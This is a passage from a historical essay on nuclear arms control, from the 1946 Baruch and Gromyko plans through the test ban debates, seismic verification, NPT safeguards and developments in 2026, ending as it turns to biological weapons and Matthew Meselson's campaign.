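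- **The veto.** No permanent member of the Security Council could block those penalties. Baruch argued that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for debate.
- **Resources.** The consultants had also put raw materials first. Baruch added that nobody could make fair plans for mining, refining and distribution until the Authority had surveyed the world's uranium and thorium.
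- **Private industry.** Instead of having the Authority own or lease every deposit, Baruch spoke of "dominion" over ores, with the form of control varying from mine to mine, and of as little interference as possible with existing private and corporate arrangements. His close advisers included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls.

The first two changes caused most of the trouble, and Baruch's own side disliked them. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other states would accept them, but Carl Spaatz of the air forces favoured sanctions. The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped to draft the UN Charter, because the administration would not let other countries order American troops into action. Baruch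 had first hoped to negotiate the abolition of all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be "a serious mistake", and Wu suspects that Baruch made the atomic plan as strict as he could to compensate.

Baruch was less exact about the bombs themselves, and a Soviet diplomat who suspected that the Americans had not decided whether to give them up would have been right. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place, but he gave no date. In October he publicly pledged to destroy them if the world joined in a pact. But at the August meeting with his delegation, Admiral Richmond Turner had pointed out that the country had made no definite commitment to do so, and thought it might be dangerous to let the public believe otherwise. Hancock admitted that the delegation had not decided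 whether any bombs should exist in the end. General George Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the Security Council.

### The Gromyko Plan

Andrei Gromyko replied to Baruch on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, whose title began *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). States would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making them, and to destroy all stocks within three months. They would also pass laws within six months setting severe penalties for violations, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Any country could sign, including those outside the United Nations.

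Gromyko also proposed two committees, one on the exchange of scientific information and the other on ways to ensure that states obeyed the ban. Control would therefore come after the treaty, in a form that nobody had yet agreed on. The permanent members would keep their veto.

The Soviet case was stronger than those three pages suggest. In the summer of 1946 only one country had atomic bombs, and it was still making them. It tested two at Bikini in July, while its delegate was urging the world to renounce them. Gromyko argued that month, in a speech reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, that nobody could reconcile producing atomic weapons with using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. A ban would have removed the existing danger within a few months. The American plan would have left it in place for years, and meanwhile would have put the Soviet Union's mines and atomic industry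 under an international body. Most UN members sided with the United States, so Soviet officials could expect to be outvoted on that body. The Soviet Union had also just survived an invasion from the west, and foreign staff with free access to the country might learn what was worth bombing and how badly the war had weakened it.

Critics complained that Gromyko left punishment to the offender's own courts. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he called this a misinterpretation on 31 July because the Security Council could also impose sanctions. That was a weak answer, since the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. If so, a government that doubted others would cooperate had no other safeguard.

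### Who would give up what, and when

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but their plans put the steps in nearly opposite orders. Baruch left the middle stages for the treaty to define, so the American rows below are a reconstruction from his speech and the consultants' report.

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
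| American plan: negotiation | Enough theory for others to understand the plan | Nothing | Moscow learns some physics |
| American plan: treaty and ore survey | Control of its ore, further technical information, its veto on punishment | Control of its ore, its closed territory, its veto on punishment and, without ore, its own bomb programme | Washington learns how much uranium the Soviet Union has and perhaps how far its programme has got; Moscow learns about Western ore |
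| American plan: transfer of plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the skill to run them | Any plants it has built | Moscow learns how to make fissile material on a large scale |
| American plan: end of the bombs | Its bombs, its bomb factories and the secrets of design | Nothing more | Both can check, through the Authority, that the bombs have gone |
| Gromyko Plan: first three months | All its bombs and the right to make more | The right to make bombs | Neither learns anything it can check |
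| Gromyko Plan: first six months | Nothing more, but it passes a criminal law | Nothing more, but it passes a criminal law | Each can read the other's law |
| Gromyko Plan: later, if agreed | Some privacy at its plants | Some privacy at its plants | Whatever the inspectors are allowed to see |

Groves told the August meeting that the stages of the American plan would need at least five years, even if they overlapped. Under a treaty that came into force at the start of 1947, the United States would have given up its last bombs in 1952 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Moscow would have had to stop a programme that was less than three years from success, and the Americans would not have finished disarming until more than two years after the date of that test.

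If the agreement had broken down after the ore survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where to find the Soviet mines. Soviet officials could have expelled the geologists but not recovered their maps. If it had broken down after the first three months of the Gromyko Plan, the United States would have had no bombs while the Red Army remained in central Europe. But it could have started building them again, because it would still have had Oak Ridge, Hanford and the fissile material from the dismantled weapons.

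In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment that called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate answered that the important thing was to control the nuclear fuel inside them. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel but refused to discuss controlling it separately from destroying the bombs, and the two sides could not even agree on what "destruction" meant. The Americans had the better argument, even from the standpoint of Soviet security, because a ban that left the material in American hands would not have protected the Soviet Union for long.

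Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought his own government had the order wrong. In a letter to Truman of 23 July 1946, which *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946) reprints in part, he asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb, and also had long-range bombers and bases within a thousand miles of their coast. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under Baruch's plan, it would show both at once, and the Americans would then decide whether to go on playing.

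The newspapers obtained the letter in September, and Truman asked Wallace to resign. Wallace and Baruch met to settle their differences but failed, according to an editors' note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Baruch then told the press that Wallace's account was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the impasse.

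Baruch was right that the United States could not have learned the Soviets' secrets and then withdrawn without breaking its word, because he had said in June that the treaty would fix the stages, or at least the rules for moving between them. Hancock made the same point privately in August, when he told the military men that the decision to dispose of the bombs could not be America's alone. But Wallace was right about the order of the stages, though he underestimated what the Soviets had to bargain with. In the same letter, he warned that if the United States attacked Russia, the Red Army would promptly occupy all of continental Europe. Bush wanted to keep the bomb because of that army, and neither plan asked Stalin to reduce the army's size.

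Wallace proposed a treaty that set out a definite sequence of events. Writing down dates and conditions in advance might have eased some of the Soviet suspicion. Bush had similarly argued in Acheson's committee for stages clear enough to make the plan acceptable. In August the delegation told the military that it might need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks. The UNAEC's final report, in May 1948, still had only the general paragraph on stages from its first report.

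### The negotiations

The UNAEC's twelve members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. In July Gromyko told one of its committees that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The members then set the political questions aside and asked their scientists whether control was technically possible. In October the scientists reported that they had found no reason in the available facts to think it was impossible. The Soviet scientist went along with the report but called its conclusions hypothetical, because most of the facts had come from the Americans and were incomplete.

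Neither government was looking for a middle position. Hancock told the August meeting that the delegation did not intend to compromise on basic principles. He had avoided the word "compromise" in public because he did not want to sound rigid or suggest that he might give way. Eberstadt did not even want to think about an alternative plan, because he feared people would conclude that the Americans had meant the first one to be refused and had wanted an atomic alliance against Russia all along. Groves thought the Americans should negotiate patiently whether or not the Russians were likely to accept, so that world opinion, and American scientists in particular, would support whatever the United States did next.

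Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Moscow on 12 October that the delegation's "passive defense" was failing because it seemed to oppose all verification. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Molotov suggested this because the Americans were gaining a political advantage from the issue, and Stalin agreed two days later. The proposal was a real change in the Soviet position on paper, but it did not accept international ownership or drop the demand for a ban first.

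Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. In December he asked the Commission to find that a ban on its own could not ensure peaceful use, and that it had to be part of a single treaty covering the whole system of control. On 30 December the UNAEC adopted a report along these lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation a few days later, he called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote showed that the other members preferred the American plan, or at least did not want to oppose the United States, but the plan needed the Soviet Union's consent and did not get it.

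The report went to the Security Council, which could not agree either and sent the matter back in March 1947. The Soviet Union then offered inspectors "periodic" visits to declared plants but would not let them stay permanently. The majority complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored secret plants. In September, the Soviet Union voted against the UNAEC's second report.

### Whether the veto mattered

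Baruch and Gromyko both treated the question of the veto as essential. Removing it was the only part of the American plan that Gromyko attacked directly in his first reply, which might suggest that Baruch wrecked an otherwise acceptable proposal by insisting on it.

Removing the veto would probably have achieved little against a great power. If the Soviet Union had seized a plutonium reactor, the only effective punishment would have been war, and a Security Council vote would not have made that war easier to fight. Other states did not need the Council's permission to defend themselves either. Baruch's delegation pointed out in a memorandum that Article 51 of the Charter already allowed collective self-defence against armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might count some preparations for atomic war as an attack. Removing the veto would have had more effect on smaller countries with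 a powerful ally, because neither Moscow nor Washington could have blocked sanctions against its allies.

The Americans were less opposed to the veto than Baruch made them sound. At the August meeting, Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, the body of officers that advised the Security Council, should certify when each stage was complete, partly because this "would have the merit of retaining the veto". Eberstadt thought this was a very good suggestion. Under that arrangement, the United States could have refused to move to the stage at which it gave up its bombs, while giving up its right to block punishment for anyone who broke the rules.

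Even if Baruch had dropped the point, the Soviet Union would still have objected to foreign ownership, free access and the order of stages. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on the negotiations and whom Wu cites, thought the dispute let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". He also saw a missed opening in 1947, when a Soviet amendment would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for the failure to explore it, but Baruch had resigned that January. The opening was also narrow, because it concerned how inspectors would make their rules, not what would happen to a state that broke them. Still, Baruch's insistence led to months of argument over punishing violators when the two sides had not agreed what the Authority would own or when the United States would give up its bombs.

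In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the UNAEC's reports, but the resolution could not have made Moscow sign a treaty. That autumn the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, endorsed the majority plan by forty votes to six, which made no difference either. The talks dragged on until the Assembly suspended them in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test.

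## The case for limited treaties: the nuclear test ban and safeguards

By 1955 governments could hardly have carried out the plans of 1946 even if they had wanted to. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had atomic bombs, and no outsider knew how much fissile material their plants had already made. That May the Soviet government acknowledged that inspectors could no longer be sure of finding every hidden weapon. Many scientists concluded that states should first agree on limited measures they could check, and leave the ownership of uranium and the abolition of the bomb for later.

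A ban on nuclear testing was the obvious first treaty to pursue. A large explosion in the open air produces sound and radioactive dust that other countries can detect from a distance, so a ban might need few foreign inspectors. If one side cheated, the other would fall behind in weapons research but would still have its bombs. Supporters also hoped that one successful treaty would make the next easier to negotiate. But even if every country complied, a test ban would not eliminate any existing weapons.

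### From the Manifesto to Pugwash

In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) went much further than a limited treaty and called for an end to war. They thought it an illusion that war could continue without modern weapons. They argued that any promise not to use hydrogen bombs would lapse when fighting began, because a side that failed to make them would lose. But they would welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step". It might reduce tension between East and West, and it would lessen the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other was sincere.

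The nine other signatories included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller. Both added footnotes. Joliot-Curie wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Muller wanted a balanced reduction of all armaments at the same time. This would have addressed the old American worry about giving up the bomb while the Soviet Union kept its army.

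The Manifesto asked scientists to meet and assess the danger. A Soviet delegation came to a preliminary meeting in London that August, but organisational and political difficulties delayed the full conference for two years, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1957, 22 scientists met at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Leo Szilard attended, as did Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who had warned Moscow in 1946 that its delegation seemed to oppose all verification. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, became secretary of the continuing organisation.

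Participants at Pugwash came as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out an idea without committing their governments. At the first conference they jointly estimated that fallout, or radioactive debris, from the previous six years of nuclear tests would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next 30 years, an increase of about 1 per cent. They cautioned that the true number might be several times larger or smaller.

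### Pauling's petition and the fallout estimates

Linus Pauling had started a petition two months earlier, after a speech at Washington University in St Louis. He drafted it with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. It asked for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. The signatories argued that every test added to the radiation that damaged people's health and the genes of future generations, and that an agreement would be easier to reach while only three countries had the bomb. They also called a test ban a first step towards wider disarmament.

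More than 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's petition within a few weeks. He and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, then sent it abroad. They had 9,235 signatures when they gave it to the UN secretary-general in January 1958, and later additions brought the total to 11,021, from 49 countries. A Senate subcommittee afterwards summoned Pauling to explain how he had collected them.

The petition contained no casualty figures, but in 1957 Pauling separately said that about 10,000 people had died or were dying of leukaemia because of the tests. Such estimates rested on the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe and that risk rises in proportion to exposure. The geneticist Edward Lewis had found support for this assumption that year in the records of four groups who had received far larger doses, among them survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and patients treated with X-rays. Lewis put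 the risk at about two extra cases of leukaemia a year for every million people exposed to one rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. At that rate, if 2.8 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time, each received a tenth of a rad, there would be about 560 extra cases a year.

Pauling's largest estimates of harm came from carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that forms when neutrons from a bomb hit nitrogen in the air. It enters all living tissue and takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. In an article in *Science* in November 1958, Pauling estimated that the carbon-14 from one year's tests, about 30 megatons, would eventually cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. He expected about ten times as many deaths before birth or in childhood. Andrei Sakharov, who was then designing Soviet hydrogen bombs, separately estimated the same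 year that there would be about 10,000 victims per megaton, roughly half the rate that Pauling's figures imply.

Neither man could have confirmed such numbers by counting patients, because the extra cases would be scattered among far more numerous cases with other causes, and most of the predicted victims had not yet been born. The estimates depended on the assumption that effects seen at high doses shrink in proportion to the dose. Most radiation authorities still use that assumption when they set safety limits, though they cannot test it directly at doses as small as those from fallout.

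### The baby teeth

Researchers could measure how much fallout was getting into children. Strontium-90, a product of fission, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in growing bones and teeth. Baby teeth are especially useful because much of each tooth forms around the time of birth, and researchers can collect it when it falls out six or seven years later.

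The Greater St Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and local residents that included Commoner, began collecting children's teeth with the city's two dental schools in December 1958. The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey and aimed to collect 50,000 teeth a year. Parents filled in a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, and whether the baby had drunk breast milk or formula. Each child who gave a tooth got a badge. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure well, so chemists grouped teeth from similar children and tested them together.

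Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 in teeth rose through the early 1950s. The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970, and later analyses showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

The increase in strontium-90 was strong evidence of exposure, since hardly any existed before the bomb. But the survey did not show that the children became ill, and a fiftyfold rise from almost nothing could still be a small dose. The most striking result came too late to affect the treaty of 1963, because children born that year did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Before the treaty, parents and politicians knew only that there had been a smaller rise and that it was continuing.

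### Teller's reply

Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the American hydrogen bomb, thought the danger from fallout was trivial. In *Life* magazine in February 1958, he and the physicist Albert Latter compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Teller pointed out that people accept larger differences in natural radiation when they move to a city at high altitude. In a televised debate with Pauling that month, he said that nobody had proved such low doses harmful and that they might do no harm at all.

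Pauling and Teller could both be nearly right about the size of the risk. If Pauling's 55,000 children were spread evenly over 8,000 years, they would amount to about seven a year worldwide. The real figure would have been higher at first, before the oceans absorbed much of the radioactive carbon. A family could reasonably ignore such a risk, but a government that ordered a test was imposing it on billions of people, most of whom had no say and got nothing in return. Teller's comparison with smoking did not answer that objection, because smokers choose to smoke.

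Teller's stronger argument was that tests could lead to smaller weapons for use against armies, warheads that could stop incoming missiles, explosives for digging harbours, and "clean" bombs that drew most of their energy from fusion and so scattered less strontium-90. In June 1957 he and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing could produce these clean bombs. They would have done less to address Pauling's other worry, carbon-14, because fusion also releases neutrons that produce it.

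He also argued that a complete treaty "could be neither policed nor enforced" and would leave American security dependent on Russian truthfulness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962). Whether a ban could be policed was partly a question about instruments, which both sides sent experts to Geneva to answer in 1958.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

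Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met from 1 July to 21 August. They recommended combining several methods:

- **Sound.** Sensitive barometers would register the pressure wave from an explosion in the air, and underwater microphones would pick up explosions at sea.
- **Debris.** Ground stations and aircraft would collect radioactive particles, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear.
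- **Radio.** Receivers would record the brief radio pulse from an explosion above ground.
- **Ground waves.** Seismometers would detect explosions underground.

The system needed 160 to 170 land stations around the world and about ten ships. The stations would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and 1,700 kilometres apart on quieter land, with some 30 staff at each. The experts thought the network had a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to one kiloton in the lower atmosphere and about five kilotons underground. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

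Underground tests were harder to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station should be a push, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But background noise can hide the first movement of a weak signal. The experts expected the network to fail to identify between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites to rule out tests.

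The experts' figures for underground explosions relied heavily on a single American test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. When the United States set off more underground explosions in October 1958, the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. American officials announced in January 1959 that the proposed network could identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. The new measurements were real, but Soviet negotiators understandably accused the Americans of going back on an agreed report.

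### Muffled explosions and the quota of inspections

In 1959, at Teller's suggestion, Latter worked out how a state might hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits close to the rock, so the explosion crushes the rock and sends out a strong shock. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger wall, and the rock flexes and springs back without breaking. Physicists call this decoupling. Latter calculated that it might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

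Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who favoured the ban, accepted the theory but disagreed with Teller about whether anyone would use it. A cavity for even one kiloton in salt would have to be about 50 metres across, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a serious programme would mean digging enormous holes in secret. In 1960 Bethe argued that the Soviet Union would not go to the trouble of negotiating a treaty only to break it the next day. He had taken part in the Geneva talks and thought the Soviet scientists sincere. About a year later, the Soviet Union ended the voluntary pause in testing that the powers had observed since late 1958. This cast doubt on Bethe's judgment of Soviet intentions, though openly ending a voluntary pause is different from secretly violating a treaty.

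A test in 1966 lowered the estimate. The United States exploded a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the cavity cut the apparent yield by a factor of about 70, which Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives as the largest reduction on record. Cavities in harder rock would reduce it by a factor of only 20 to 40. Negotiators in the early 1960s had only the larger, theoretical estimate.

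They tried to settle the remaining doubt with a yearly quota of on-site inspections. The Americans first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory and had reduced this to seven by February 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, and believed that American negotiators had told his officials this would be enough. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists had suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations so that fewer inspections would be needed. Khrushchev also offered to accept three of these stations, but the Kennedy administration wanted more of them and still wanted the inspections.

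The gap between three and seven inspections a year looks small. If inspectors chose at random among 100 unexplained tremors in a year, they would have a 3 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single hidden test with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Good intelligence would improve the odds in either case. Each leader also had political reasons for refusing to concede more. Khrushchev thought inspectors would spy, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty.

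In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the problem of verifying an underground ban by leaving underground tests legal, as long as the radioactive debris did not cross a border. The treaty created no inspectorate, because each country could watch for the banned explosions with its own instruments. Andrei Gromyko, who had argued in 1946 for banning nuclear weapons first and agreeing on controls later, signed for the Soviet Union on 5 August. Historians disagree about how much the scientists' campaign contributed to the treaty.

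The treaty did much more to reduce fallout, the problem Pauling had publicised, than to slow the arms race. Strontium-90 in milk and children's teeth fell in the following years, although France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, notes that the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

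### Inspection without ownership

During the test-ban talks, governments were building a second limited system, for civilian nuclear material. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to which states would contribute uranium and other fissile material from their stocks. The agency would store the material and distribute it for peaceful use. The proposal kept a little of the 1946 plan, since an international body would hold some of the material, but it left the mines, the enrichment plants and the bombs with their owners.

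Soviet officials were sceptical. Foreign Minister Molotov pointed out to the Americans in 1954 that power reactors would make material for bombs, as the consultants had explained in 1946. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations anyway, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate civilian atomic energy worldwide. It also supported India and other developing countries that objected to safeguards.

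The IAEA opened in 1957 and never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. Countries with nuclear technology mostly sold fuel and reactors directly to customers and asked the agency to check how they were used. Inspectors therefore took on the job of watching dangerous plants in national hands, which the consultants had thought hopeless. At first they covered only the plants or materials that a government had agreed to submit, so a state could accept inspectors at one reactor and keep them out of another.

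The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed most of that gap, because its safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in states without nuclear weapons. Those states promised never to acquire the bomb, and in return kept their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

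As in Baruch's plan, the countries without bombs had to act first. They submitted to inspection within a fixed time, while the nuclear powers gave no date for disarming. India refused to join for this reason and tested a device in 1974. Most other governments decided they would be safer if their neighbours were also bound. By 2026 the treaty had 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

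In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an American or Soviet alliance, or found the cost too high. IAEA inspectors also missed a large secret programme in Iraq, discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had concentrated on material that governments declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to accept it.

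Iran's case shows the limits of inspection. The treaty does not forbid a state to enrich uranium, so a government can come close to building a bomb while its declared plants remain under inspection. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and allow extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2018 and that Iran kept complying for a time, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. The inspectors could report each change but could not hold either government to the deal.

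### The treaties in 2026

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. The negotiating conference in Geneva worked by consensus and could not agree on the text, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. It has not entered into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states.

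Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing in 2026. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had done neither (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications in July, when Tonga joined.

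Governments have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The CTBTO has recorded fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. Its monitoring network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 and uses updated versions of most of the methods the experts chose in 1958. It can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the yield the experts had hoped to detect underground. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

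The argument over muffled tests returned in February 2026, when an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a denial by its ambassador in Vienna, who cited a statement that the monitoring network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. A few days later the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, but said it could not determine their cause. A Norwegian seismic institute, NORSAR, found features that an explosion might produce but said an earthquake could produce them too.

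DiNanno had also said that China was preparing for tests in the hundreds of tons. A 400-ton explosion in a rock cavity might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Liang cites a 2020 report that the network may detect explosions of a few tens of tons or less at known test sites, where it can compare them with records of earlier tests, so such a test would be close to the limit of detection. But detecting a tremor does not establish its cause. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such disputes, but they are unavailable partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

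President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not include nuclear explosions (Associated Press, 2025). In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test, one whose seismic signal is muffled. NNSA (2026) compared decoupling to the way a stealth aircraft looks smaller on radar.

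Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the ban, thinks that if one power resumed explosive testing, the others would follow. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he proposed that the nuclear states meanwhile agree on voluntary technical checks at their test sites. There has been some movement in that direction. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

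Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names the conflict over Iran as the main cause of the failure.

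Like Iran, the five nuclear powers were an obstacle. They agreed on little else, but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Most members kept wording in support of the test ban despite American opposition, but the document was not adopted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear powers themselves did not disarm.

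On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

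## The case for banning weapons while leaving research free

Biology has no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to count, because the microbes that could be used in a weapon also cause natural disease, and a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. International ownership on the 1946 model would have meant taking over vaccine plants, hospital laboratories and many university departments.

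Many biologists and chemists wanted states to ban the weapons but leave research free. A weapons programme needs munitions, field trials and far larger stocks than medicine could use, and a treaty could forbid all of these without stopping medical experiments. Supporters also saw open science as a safeguard, since it is hard to hide a weapons project in a laboratory that publishes its work and welcomes foreign visitors. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson (1988) called for "open laboratories and free communication among biological scientists".

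In the 1960s international law fell far short of banning the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war but did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). Many governments had also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it.

### Meselson's campaign

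Meselson was known for an experiment that showed how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963 he took a temporary job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. A colonel showed him a seven-storey building with false windows and said the Army made anthrax there because anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

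Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was a reason for the United States to stop developing them. It was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. If it developed a cheap one, poorer countries could copy it. An official could accept this argument without trusting the Soviet Union or having any moral objection to germ warfare.

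He wrote papers for the agency, but few people took an interest at first. By his account, that changed when the West German defence minister asked for authority to fire American chemical weapons stored in Germany. The request went to a committee of cabinet members, and officials who had to advise them started reading his papers.

He also campaigned outside government. In September 1966 he and other scientists started a petition to President Johnson, which they delivered on 14 February 1967. According to their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), more than 5,000 scientists had signed, including 17 Nobel laureates. They wanted a White House study of the whole subject and a promise that the United States would never use such weapons first. They also wanted the country to stop using tear gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam, because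 they believed using any chemical weapon in combat weakened the barriers against using others.

Kramer reported in Harvard's student newspaper that four of the scientists met for an hour and a half with Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, and an official from the arms control agency. In his memo *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Hornig (1967) assured the president that the petition was not just a disguised attack on his Vietnam policy. He suggested that the United States publicly promise not to use such weapons first, with exceptions for riot gas and herbicides, which the petitioners most wanted to stop. The secretary of defense had already agreed to a similar statement but did not want to press for it over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The memo gave Johnson two options to approve or reject, and he marked neither.

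### Nixon's decision

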